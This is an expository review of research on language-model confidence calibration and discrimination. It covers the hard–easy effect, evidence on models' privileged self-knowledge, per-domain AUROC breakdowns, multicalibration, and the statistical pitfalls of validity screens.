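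Answers with higher confidence were generally more accurate, but several models were strongly overconfident. Sonnet 5 had the best calibration. It was also right on 87% of the 7,561 questions for which it gave a usable reply, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5 and 41% for GPT-5.4 nano.

Calibration was worse on 1,000 questions with images from the MMMU-Pro test. Accuracy ranged from 27% to 64%, and all eight models tested were overconfident. Sonnet 5's average confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy, and the largest gap was 59.6 points. The short reply format left little room for written reasoning, so these models might do better in normal use.

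Some of the difference between the two tests is due to one being harder. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly can be overconfident by as much as 70 percentage points, while one that answers 90% correctly can be overconfident by at most 10. A smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on an easier test is therefore weak evidence of better calibration.

### The hard–easy effect

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the actual probability, so the researchers can compare the stated probability with that instead of with a single right or wrong outcome.

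When the guess had to be within one year of the right answer, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but their actual chance of being right was 9.6%. With 20 years' leeway, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the kind of model. The last row of the table shows how many points overconfidence rises for each point of added difficulty. The value would be 0 if confidence followed difficulty exactly and 1 if it ignored difficulty.

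| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

Both groups' guesses were close to the maximum possible accuracy of 56.8%, so better guesses can't explain the difference in calibration. The most extreme models were Claude Haiku 3, whose figure of 0.996 means that difficulty had almost no effect on its confidence, and DeepSeek-R1, at 0.053. The models may have seen the life tables in training, but that should have helped both their guesses and their confidence.

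People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect and which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977. Some later explanations cited motives, such as a wish to feel competent, but Michael and colleagues prefer a statistical one. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through an imperfect judgement of difficulty. Random errors in that judgement are enough to produce the effect.

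Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each hard question and a 90% chance on each easy one, and half of the questions are hard. It usually states the correct figure as its confidence, but on a random quarter of the questions it states the other one. Its average confidence on the hard questions is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 90 = 67.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. On the easy questions it is 82.5%, which is 7.5 points too low. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, so the model is not overconfident overall.

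Errors like these could explain most of the remaining miscalibration in the reasoning models, whose average confidence is within a point of the truth. They don't fully explain the miscalibration in the chat models, whose average is 14 points too high. Even if the errors are statistical in origin, the user still reads 34% when the chance is 10%.

An evaluator can also accidentally make a model look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones by defining "hard" questions as the ones that model got wrong. This happens however well calibrated the model is. Difficulty has to be measured independently of the model's own answers, such as from life tables or other models' results.

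### When a newer model scores better

A model's AUROC can rise because it reports lower confidence in its wrong answers or because it no longer makes the errors it was most confident in. Cacioli tries to separate these causes in his atlas by comparing models question by question. He takes the questions that an older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70, counts how many the newer model gets right, and measures how confidence has changed on the rest.

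| Models | AUROC | Confident errors | Corrected | Change in confidence on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.7 | 0.708 to 0.792 | 80 | 45.0% | −6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 0.798 to 0.792 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 to V3.2 | 0.716 to 0.734 | 160 | 37.5% | −2.0 |
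| DeepSeek V3.2 to R1 | 0.734 to 0.769 | 135 | 47.4% | −1.8 |

Cacioli attributes the Gemma gain mainly to corrected errors. Gemma 4 corrected most of the older model's confident errors, but its confidence hardly fell on those that remained. On 32 questions that only the older model got right, Gemma 4's stated confidence averaged 90.8%. He attributes the gain from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 to better self-monitoring, because confidence on the remaining errors fell from 89.1% to 81.2%.

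The Gemma result is less clear. Removing errors at random would leave AUROC the same on average, so the errors that remain must rank lower among Gemma 4's answers than the old ones did among Gemma 3's. Confidence rose by 2.4 points on the corrected questions and fell by 2.7 on the others (p = .052), and a 5-point gap matters when nearly all the figures are above 90. Gemma 4 therefore seems to rank its answers better, but a reader who takes its stated confidence literally would still trust its errors.

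Question selection probably explains little of the drop in Opus's confidence, although confidence tends to fall on any set of questions chosen because it was high. The threshold of 70 excluded only 6 of Opus 4.1's 86 errors, and confidence did not fall from Opus 4.5 to 4.7, where Cacioli used the same rule. A better reason for caution is that Opus 4.5 also lowered its confidence by 7.8 points on the questions where it corrected Opus 4.1's errors. It may have become better at recognising difficult questions without becoming better at telling which of them it would get wrong.

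### Shared difficulty or self-knowledge?

Questions that are difficult for one model tend to be difficult for others, so a model's confidence could help predict its accuracy without reflecting anything specific to that model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether confidence also reflects what is specific to each model. They gave 20 models questions from six benchmarks in general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. In the main test, before attempting a problem, each model answered yes or no when asked whether it could solve it.

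Moran and Whiting first measured how far the models agreed about difficulty. They used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each yes as a hidden score above that model's own threshold, because an ordinary correlation understates agreement when some models answer yes much more readily than others. Suppose one model answers yes to 80% of the questions and another answers yes to 30%, all of which are among the first model's 80%. The two could be ranking the questions identically, but the ordinary correlation between their answers would be only 0.33, while the tetrachoric correlation would be 1.

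Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to find out how many separate scales the models' judgements required. On general-knowledge questions, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation. The models mostly agreed on which questions were hard but differed in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. This pattern was weaker on exam and legal questions. On mathematics and programming, the data did not fit the method's assumptions, so they treat those results as exploratory.

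The shared scale was only a moderate guide to actual difficulty. On general knowledge, its correlation with the models' results was 0.59, but this fell to 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all the models succeeded or failed, or nearly all gave the same judgement. (Removing the extremes lowers almost any correlation, so the drop exaggerates the problem.)

The most direct test compared two models at a time to see whether a model that predicted it could solve a problem did better than one that predicted it couldn't. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average association was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Even this small association disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy.

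The exception was MATH, another set of mathematics problems, where the association was 0.072 and held even between equally accurate models. It came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it and then said yes. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because the model has used the ability it was supposed to assess. An evaluator may not care about the distinction, but producing a confidence statement this way takes about as much computation as answering the question.

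They also compared seven cases in which a model judged the same questions 20 times. In six of them, the average judgement of all the models predicted that model's success better than its own repeated judgements did. This suggests that models lack private knowledge about their own success, but averaging also cancels out the models' separate mistakes, so the average could predict better even if each model had some private knowledge.

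The main limitation is that the models judged questions before answering them. In most evaluations of stated confidence, the model judges an existing answer, so it can assess the answer as well as the question.

### The case for privileged self-knowledge

Other researchers have found signs that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical questions and trained a second model to predict the first model's responses from the same facts. The first model's predictions were more accurate. However, the experiment tested whether a model could predict its behaviour, not whether it could tell if its answers were correct, and the advantage was often absent outside simple tasks.

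Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that language models can assess an answer as they produce it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, they studied the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B and two other models and found a signal related to confidence at the line break just after the answer, before the request for a confidence. When they copied this activity from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The signal also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. However, another model that read the same question and answer might assess them just as well.

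In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as each read a question. They then trained simple classifiers to predict from this activity whether a given model would answer correctly. Across all questions, a model's own activity mostly predicted its success no better than another model's did. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a classifier could score well on one model by predicting the other's success.

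Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its success better than the other model's activity did in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. The test is somewhat biased against the other model's activity, since any sign of that model's own success points the wrong way on these questions. But such a sign would be specific to one model, so the result is still evidence against a purely shared sense of difficulty. In mathematics, a model's own activity had no advantage, which fits Moran and Whiting's view that models judge these problems by working on them.

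*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also compared how well models predict their own and each other's success. Without extra training, they were not consistently better at predicting their own. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

These findings can largely be reconciled if models have some information about their own success but don't fully use it when they state their confidence. Moran and Whiting's own data suggest this. On legal questions, Gemini Flash's repeated judgements had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A simple classifier that counted features of the question and of the model's reasoning, such as hedging words, reached 0.79. It also beat the model's own judgement on exam questions and on MATH.

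### What the dispute changes for an evaluator

A system that uses one model and withholds doubtful answers can work even if the model has no self-knowledge. If hard questions produce more errors and lower confidence, withholding the least confident answers will reduce the error rate, whatever the source of the confidence. The evaluator should still check whether using a cheaper model's confidence in the same answers would reduce the error rate as much.

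Confidence can also make human checking more efficient, even if it is neither calibrated nor specific to the model. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence and simulated checking a random sample from each group to estimate the model's overall accuracy. With 200 answers checked and each group sampled in proportion to its size, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points. The standard formula for a simple random sample gives about 2.8, so grouping achieves the same precision with roughly a fifth fewer checks. But checking equal numbers from each group gave an error of 4.6 points, which is worse than not grouping.

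The dispute matters most when a system has to choose between models. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions. Both are right on 70%, both are wrong on 10%, and only one is right on the remaining 20%, each model equally often. A system that picked the correct answer whenever either model gave it would reach 90%. If confidence reflects only how hard a question is for both models, the system can't use it to choose between them on that 20%, and accuracy stays at 80%. A high AUROC for each model separately doesn't show that comparing their confidences will help, so an evaluator should test confidence for this purpose on the questions where exactly one model is right.

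## When can results be broken down by domain?

An overall score combines a model's answers on every subject in a test. If the model's confidence is calibrated differently in law than in algebra, the combined score may be wrong for both. Evaluators can score each subject separately, but each score is then based on fewer questions and far fewer wrong answers.

### How pooling changes a score

Pooling results across domains can make calibration look better than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose half of a test's questions are about history and half about mathematics, and a model states 80% confidence on all of them. It gets 90% of the history questions and 70% of the mathematics questions right. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the pooled ECE is 0. The ECE within each subject is 0.10, because the model is underconfident by 10 percentage points in history and overconfident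 by 10 in mathematics.

Pooling can also make discrimination look better than it is. Suppose a model states 95% on 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, and states 70% on 100 hard questions and gets 50 right. Within each set, every answer has the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5. The pooled test has 140 correct answers and 60 errors, which makes 8,400 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 4,500 of them and lower confidence in 500, and the other 3,400 are ties:

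pooled AUROC = (4,500 + 3,400 / 2) / 8,400 = 0.74

This model's confidence is lower on hard questions than on easy ones, but among the hard questions it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. It is therefore useful to a router that receives both easy and hard questions, but not to someone who asks only hard ones.

Pooled AUROC can also be too low. Suppose a model's stated confidence in law is 95% on correct answers and 90% on errors, while in medicine it is 80% on correct answers and 70% on errors. AUROC is 1 in each subject. But if the model gets 50 of 100 law questions and 90 of 100 medical questions right, the pooled AUROC is 0.46, because every law error has higher confidence than every correct medical answer. A separate threshold for each subject would separate every error from the correct answers.

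AUROC compares pairs made up of one correct and one incorrect answer. In a test with six domains of similar size and accuracy, about five-sixths of these pairs combine answers from different domains. For GPT-5.4 in Cacioli's atlas of stated confidence, the share is 84%. The model's AUROC averages 0.695 when each domain is scored separately but is 0.649 when all six are pooled, so its confidence separates correct from incorrect answers less well between domains than within them.

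Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found calibration errors cancelling out across domains in real data. They measured the token confidence of LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model, on MMLU's 57 subjects. ECE was lower for all the questions pooled together than for most individual subjects. Part of this difference is a sampling effect, since small samples raise ECE and MMLU has only about 250 questions per subject. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a second data set with larger samples.

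They also chose a single confidence threshold that should give 90% accuracy on the pooled questions, then applied it to 2,000 different mixtures of subjects. PaLM2-Large reached 90% accuracy in only 64% of the mixtures, and LLaMA-65B in 59%. Near misses count as failures, so these figures don't show how far accuracy fell short. When a small model read 20 ungraded questions from a mixture and adjusted the threshold, the success rates rose to 85% and 89%, but the system also withheld more correct answers.

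### Domain differences in the atlas

To compare discrimination across domains, Cacioli sorted 56 of the MMLU subjects into six domains before the analysis and drew 250 questions from each. The table gives each domain's average AUROC over 33 models, and the number of models that had their highest or lowest AUROC in that domain.

| Domain | Mean AUROC | First in | Last in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
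| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Six domains give 15 pairs to compare. Even if the domains did not differ, 15 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive more than half the time. Cacioli therefore used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 15, the next smallest by 14, and so on. Eight pairs differed significantly before the correction and four after it. Discrimination was better on applied questions than on formal reasoning, natural science, social questions and the humanities. The advantage over factual recall was not significant after the correction, and the data don't distinguish natural science from formal reasoning at all.

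Easy questions don't explain the result, because models had their lowest average accuracy on applied questions (83%) and their highest in the humanities (92%). Cacioli suggests that answers in law, medicine or accounting often depend on a specific fact that a model either has or lacks, while formal reasoning can reach a wrong answer through plausible steps. He did not test this explanation.

The order of the domains may not hold for other questions, because all 33 models answered the same set. A few misleading questions in natural science could lower the AUROC of many models at once. When Cacioli compared individual subjects instead of groups, the applied subjects did not rank significantly higher than the formal and science subjects (p = .18). On a scale from 1 (best) to 47, the average rank was 19.6 for applied subjects, 21.1 for science and 28.8 for formal reasoning.

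The groups are also rather arbitrary. If "natural science" were a coherent domain, models that discriminate well in one science subject would tend to do so in the others. But across models, the correlation between two subjects' AUROCs averaged 0.17, whether the subjects came from the same group or from different ones. A group's score therefore depends a good deal on which subjects the evaluator puts in it.

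### Why one model's profile is unreliable

Averaging over 33 models removes much of the noise in their individual results, but a single model's six scores are still noisy. The typical model made only 20 errors in a domain, and 28 of the 198 combinations of model and domain had fewer than ten. The median 95% interval was 0.20 wide, about twice the gap between the best and worst domains in the table.

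Cacioli split the questions into random halves and computed each model's six AUROCs on both. The typical correlation between a model's two sets of AUROCs was about 0.16, and 0.08 across a larger set of splits, but the models' overall AUROCs had a correlation of 0.87 between halves. The atlas is therefore much better evidence for comparing two models' overall discrimination than for claiming that one of them is weak in science.

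Using every MMLU question would still not produce enough errors. Estimating an AUROC of 0.75 to within ±0.05 takes about 90 errors. The humanities group contains 987 questions, on which a model of average accuracy would make about 77 errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which made 8 errors on its 250 questions, would make about 32. Estimating AUROC this precisely for accurate models requires harder questions or many more of them.

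The profiles contain some signal. Their average correlation was 0.41 between models from the same family and 0.09 between models from different families, although Anthropic's was the only family to pass a corrected test on its own. The similarity within families may arise only because related models miss the same questions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest spread, with an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 in natural science. The interval for science runs only from 0.469 to 0.497, and Cacioli concludes that the difference is not sampling noise. But the model made just seven errors in science. Its AUROC would be 0.485 if it gave its top confidence to all seven and to 159 of its 164 correct answers. In that case, a bootstrap would resample only those seven errors and never include one with lower confidence, so the interval would be far too narrow.

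The Wilson formula gives a more realistic limit. If all seven errors had top confidence, the true share of errors with top confidence could still be as low as 65%. With the other 35% at lower confidence, the AUROC would be about 0.66, well above chance but below the interval for applied questions (0.794 to 0.960). The difference may therefore be real but smaller than it looks, especially since Cacioli singled out this model for having the widest spread of the 33.

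That narrow interval also distorts one of the checks on the overall order. When Cacioli weighted each model's AUROC by its apparent precision, the average for natural science fell from 0.662 to 0.534. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, which is based on seven errors, has nearly half of the weight in that average. His simpler check, which drops every result based on fewer than ten errors, is more convincing. Applied questions still rank first, at 0.754, followed by natural science at 0.672 and formal reasoning at 0.642.

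GLM-5 stood out for the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 0.818 in the humanities and 0.602 on applied questions. Its run had stopped after 598 questions, and the two figures are based on three and four errors, respectively. Cacioli ran the test again three months later. On the same 598 questions, AUROC was again higher in the humanities than on applied questions (0.792 against 0.639), but it rose from 0.609 to 0.757 in formal reasoning and from 0.555 to 0.709 in natural science. The grades were the same in both runs on 98.5% of the questions, so the rerun mainly shows that GLM-5 answers the same questions in much the same way, and it can't show whether the pattern would hold on other humanities questions.

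### Evidence from other tests

Science also came last in Cacioli's study, which measured the token confidence of four small open models on 5,000 open-ended trivia questions. The table shows the normalised information in each domain, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes.

| Domain | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Base | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct |
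|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Pop culture | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |

The gap is large for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but tiny for Gemma, whose weakest domain was geography before Cacioli corrected the grades. An earlier version of the paper also reported that arts and literature was the strongest domain for every model, which was true only because its table left out sports and pop culture.

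The grading still contains errors. If the scorer rejects more correct answers in science than in other domains, this alone could make confidence in science look less informative. The models may also know less about science than about pop stars, and this measure doesn't adjust for that.

Together, the two studies make weak discrimination in science more plausible, because they used different models, questions and kinds of confidence. But science trivia and university exam questions are different domains, and the atlas separated natural science only from applied questions. Calibration has to be assessed separately from discrimination. In the study by Michael and colleagues, models were mostly underconfident on science questions.

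*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) breaks results down by task instead of subject. Eight models did five tasks with 10 to 24 items each. In the main finding, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score (88 out of 100) on a 24-question task that correlates confidence with correctness, and the worst (41) on a task with 12 factual questions. On those 12, it stated 100% confidence eleven times and 95% once. A system that sent only answers with stated confidence below 80% to a human reviewer would not have sent any of Flash's errors on these questions.

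Flash's confidence was flat across the 12 questions, but the 47-point gap depends heavily on the scoring. That task's score starts from the Brier score and loses up to 30 points if confidence hardly varies. Oliveira set the thresholds for these deductions after seeing the data, and the deductions lowered Flash's score by about 26 points. The grader also rejected two correct answers, "Robert B. Laughlin" because the key had no middle initial, and "Lord Ismay" because the key had "Hastings Ismay". If both counted as correct, the published formula would give Flash about 83 before the deductions and 57 after.

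The difference between the two tasks' scores doesn't mean much, because constant confidence earns 50 on the 24-question task, while on the 12-question task the score for constant confidence depends on accuracy. The tasks also asked for confidence on different scales, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100, which could explain why Flash varied its confidence on one and not the other. Flash's lead on the 24-question task is negligible. Its rank correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.551, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.80, compared with 0.542 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

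Oliveira calls the test exploratory. He required 90% agreement among the human participants and a minimum level of agreement beyond chance. None of the five tasks met both conditions. He wrote the conditions before collecting the human data but registered them publicly only afterwards.

### Is self-monitoring one ability or several?

According to Liu and colleagues, psychologists have long disagreed about whether people have one general ability to judge their own performance or separate abilities for areas such as memory and perception. Cacioli compares his trivia results to domain differences in human metacognition, but he claims only that the patterns are similar, not that they share a mechanism.

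One way to study this is to test the same people in two domains and see whether those who judge their own accuracy well in one also do so in the other. A weak correlation would be hard to interpret, because measurement noise weakens any correlation. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is as unreliable in both domains as it was between days in Rahnev's tests, even a perfectly general ability would produce a correlation of only about 0.42 between the domains.

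Evaluators can apply the same test to models. In Cacioli's atlas, the AUROCs for applied questions and formal reasoning correlate at about 0.59 across the 33 models, or about 0.44 without the four Gemma 3 models, whose AUROCs are close to chance in most domains. If a model's confidence is informative in one domain, it tends to be informative in the other. This could reflect a general ability, or only a general habit such as using more of the confidence scale. The correlations are also compatible with real differences between domains.

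Liu and colleagues know of no research on whether a single mechanism produces models' judgements in all domains. The evidence they cite for domain differences comes from an early version of Cacioli's trivia study, and he has since replaced the efficiency measure it used.

### What a breakdown needs

An evaluator should choose the domains before looking at the results, because some of the many ways to divide the questions will show a gap between domains by chance. The domains should also match how people will use the model. A hospital learns more from separate scores for cardiology and dermatology than from a single score for "applied knowledge".

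The number of errors then determines which comparisons are possible. With 90 errors in each of two domains, the margin for the difference between their AUROCs is about ±0.07, so most of the gaps in the atlas would still be too small to detect in a single model. Overconfidence is easier to break down because every answer contributes to the estimate, whether right or wrong. At 90% accuracy, 250 questions are enough to measure the difference between average confidence and accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. A test may therefore have enough questions to report overconfidence by domain but AUROC only overall.

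Each domain score needs an interval and an error count. A bootstrap interval is unreliable when all the errors in a domain have the same confidence, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's science result illustrates. Making several comparisons also requires a correction such as Holm's, applied to every pair tested, not only the interesting ones.

For domains with few errors, partial pooling is a compromise between a noisy separate score and a single overall one. It moves each domain's score towards the model's average, and moves the noisiest scores furthest:

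adjusted score = average + w × (domain score − average)

w = variance of the true domain scores / (variance of the true domain scores + sampling variance of this score)

Suppose a model's true AUROCs across domains average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Shrinking an observed score of 0.85 toward that average would give about 0.77 if the score came from 20 errors, and about 0.82 if it came from 90.

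The atlas does not use partial pooling, but its split halves allow a rough estimate of the effect. They imply a reliability of about 0.27 for a typical six-domain profile. If w were 0.27 in every domain, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's applied and science scores would shrink from 0.40 to 0.11.

### Correcting confidence by group

A developer who finds that calibration differs between domains can adjust the confidences. This is simple if the domains don't overlap, because the developer can calibrate each one separately, as *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) points out. But when domains overlap, correcting the confidences for one can worsen calibration in another. For example, a question about children's drug doses may belong to both medicine and arithmetic.

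Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a list, including groups that overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) argues that overall calibration is too weak a guarantee for language models because their performance varies greatly between tasks. A model could be underconfident about state capitals and overconfident about academic citations.

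*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes a standard procedure that compares confidence with actual accuracy for each combination of group and confidence value. It finds the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of all answers, and replaces that confidence with the accuracy. It repeats these steps until the error in every group is below a limit.

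In the example of history and mathematics, the procedure would change the 80% confidence to 90% for history and to 70% for mathematics. The Brier score would fall from 0.16 to 0.15, and the pooled AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.66. Within each subject, AUROC would stay at 0.5, so the correction wouldn't help anyone tell which mathematics answers are wrong.

The limit is looser for rare groups. A group with 1% of the questions may have up to 100 times the average squared error allowed for the whole set. Multicalibration therefore gives the weakest guarantee for small specialist topics, where the evaluator also has the fewest graded answers.

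Subject may not be the best way to divide the answers, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a single topic. Fedorova and colleagues examined computer-security answers that had received 70% to 80% confidence from a predictor already corrected by topic. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the predictor seemed well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% when it had not.

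They then had a language model label such features of the reasoning and used the labels as extra groups. In tests with Qwen3-8B on four question sets, this lowered the Brier score on new data by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topic groups alone. Compared with a single overall correction, groups based only on reasoning also improved calibration within topics. The confidences came from a separate predictor, not from Qwen's own statements. The method also needs access to written reasoning, which many users don't have.

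## In what order should the steps be taken?

An evaluator could screen a model's confidence first, then compute the overall measures, and then break the results down by domain. Cacioli argues for the first part of this order, and the small number of errors in each domain is a reason for the rest. The full argument is:

1. An overall score is meaningful only if the model's confidence is related to correctness.
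2. A response set, such as high confidence on everything, can hide or remove that relationship, and the score doesn't show which response set is responsible.
3. The screen detects response sets and missing relationships.
4. An evaluator should therefore screen first, and interpret no other measure if the signal fails.
5. Each domain contains only some of the errors, so domain scores are less precise than overall scores.
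6. The evaluator should therefore compute overall scores before domain scores.

A step can come first because later steps use its output, or because it is a gate, meaning that a bad result stops the analysis. It can also come first only in the report, so that readers see its result before the others.

The audit has to come first, because every measure uses the audited grades and confidences. The screen can be run at any point after that, because the formulas for ECE, the Brier score and AUROC don't use its verdict. An evaluator can compute the screen and all three measures from one table that lists the number of right and wrong answers at each stated confidence.

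The order of reporting also leaves little to dispute, though the gate is more controversial. A reader who knows that a model kept 96% of its errors will interpret its other scores with more care, and reporting that figure takes only a line.

### Should a failed screen stop the analysis?

The screen is useful because an overall score doesn't show why a model failed. An AUROC of 0.5 can come from a model that keeps every answer, withdraws every answer or chooses at random. This is the best argument for a gate, but it doesn't justify stopping after the screen, because the evaluator gets the same diagnosis when the other measures are reported beside it.

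A gate can also reject signals that rank answers usefully. In the atlas, 24 of the 33 models were Invalid at a cut point of 50, but Cacioli found an AUROC below 0.60 for only five. A gate would therefore have stopped the analysis of at least 19 models with an AUROC of 0.60 or more. Moving the cut point to 90 solves most of this problem, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an AUROC of 0.712, is then Indeterminate, while GPT-5.4 nano, with 0.582, is Valid.

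*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* describes a simulated filter that cut the error rate from 25% to 5% but withheld 52% of the correct answers. Given enough questions, the screen would reject this filter because it withheld so many correct answers. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much harm an error does and what happens to the withheld answers.

Only some overall scores require a link between confidence and correctness. A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence will fail the screen, but its ECE of zero is still correct. Better detection doesn't justify requiring models to pass the screen before they are scored either, since a direct test finds the same uninformative signals.

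If the model appears to be confident about everything, it makes more sense to stop before the main test than after it. An evaluator can run a pilot to check for this and change the prompt before paying for thousands of replies. At 90% accuracy, a pilot needs about 350 questions to produce the 35 errors required to confirm blanket confidence, and more if the model withdraws even one of those errors. The main test should then use new questions, because the evaluator used the pilot questions to help choose the prompt.

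### The validation that Cacioli withdrew

Using the screen as a gate would be easier to defend if its verdicts predicted how well confidence works in use. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, claimed to show this for the 20 models in his battery, but he has since withdrawn the claim. He had reported an average AUROC of 0.624 for the 14 models then classed as Valid and 0.357 for the three classed as Invalid, a difference of 2.81 standard deviations.

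The test was nearly circular. The verdicts came from the models' decisions to keep or withdraw their answers, and the AUROCs came from the same decisions on the same questions, combined with the models' bets to give four levels of confidence. Without the bets, some of the result would have been mathematically guaranteed, because a model that keeps at least 95% of its errors can't have an AUROC above 0.525 on its keep-or-withdraw decisions, even if it keeps every correct answer. The bets reduced this dependence but did not remove it.

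DeepSeek-R1 also made the difference look larger. Its AUROC was 0.031 because the software had recorded the declined questions as confident errors. Without R1, the average for the Invalid models was 0.520.

To address the charge of circularity, the paper described splitting the questions in half 1,000 times, screening on one half and measuring AUROC on the other. The difference was still 1.77 standard deviations. Cacioli later reported that this analysis had used fixed verdicts instead of screening each half again, so the questions used to measure AUROC had already helped determine the verdicts.

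Even a correct split would have been weak evidence for using a gate. If models that discriminate well on some questions also discriminate well on others, any verdict based on discrimination will predict AUROC on new questions.

### How selection inflates scores

Screening and scoring on the same answers also inflates the reported AUROCs, on average, when an evaluator reports only the models that pass. Suppose a model has a true AUROC of 0.55, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.04, which is typical of a test with about 55 errors and many more correct answers. The model passes a significance test if its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above 0.5, or above 0.578. This happens about 24% of the time, and only when chance has pushed the estimate up, so the estimates that pass average about 0.60.

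The table gives the same calculation for four true values, assuming that the estimates are normally distributed.

| True AUROC | Share that pass | Average estimate among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5% | 0.59 |
| 0.55 | 24% | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 71% | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 99.9% | 0.70 |

Selection hardly affects strong signals, but it makes weak and useless ones look alike. More data reduces the problem. About four times as many answers would lower the standard error to 0.02. A model with a true AUROC of 0.55 would then pass 71% of the time, and its passing estimates would average 0.56. The bias is also smaller if the screen uses a single cut point and the AUROC uses the original numbers, because the two results are then less closely related.

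Many researchers use a similar two-step procedure to compare two groups. They first test whether their data look normally distributed. If the data pass, they use a t test, which assumes normality, and otherwise they use the Mann–Whitney test, which doesn't. *To test or not to test* (Rochon, Gondan and Kieser, 2012) simulated this procedure with pairs of samples from the same population, so every significant difference was a false positive. The tests were meant to produce false positives 5% of the time.

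With strongly skewed data and 30 observations in each group, the t test gave 4.7% false positives when the researchers applied it to every pair of samples. The rate was 17.0% when they applied it only to pairs in which both samples had passed a normality test at the 10% level. The normality test had selected unusual samples that happened to look normal even though they came from skewed data.

Yet the two-step procedure as a whole gave only 4.8% false positives in the same setting. Few of the skewed pairs passed the normality test, and the procedure applied the Mann–Whitney test to the rest, for which it worked properly. Rochon and colleagues conclude that preliminary testing is formally incorrect but did little harm in the cases they examined, where it was at worst unnecessary.

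This reassurance applies to confidence screening only if the models that fail still get a score. The simulation ran one test or another on every pair of samples, so the two groups' errors could balance out. If an evaluator drops the models that fail, nothing offsets the inflated scores of those that pass.

The simplest remedy is to report every model's score alongside its verdict. The scores of models with a true AUROC of 0.55 then average 0.55 again, because the low estimates are included with the high ones. An average of only the Valid models would still be biased, but readers can see which models it leaves out.

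Another remedy is to screen on one set of questions and compute the scores on another. The scores of models that pass are then unbiased, but each set is smaller. If an evaluator splits the questions in the example evenly, the standard error rises to 0.057, and a model with a true AUROC of 0.55 passes only 14% of the time. Reporting every model is better unless the evaluator has to exclude some, for instance because further tests are expensive. Rochon and colleagues also suggest checking assumptions on earlier trials or pilot studies, which likewise keeps the check separate from the data being analyzed.

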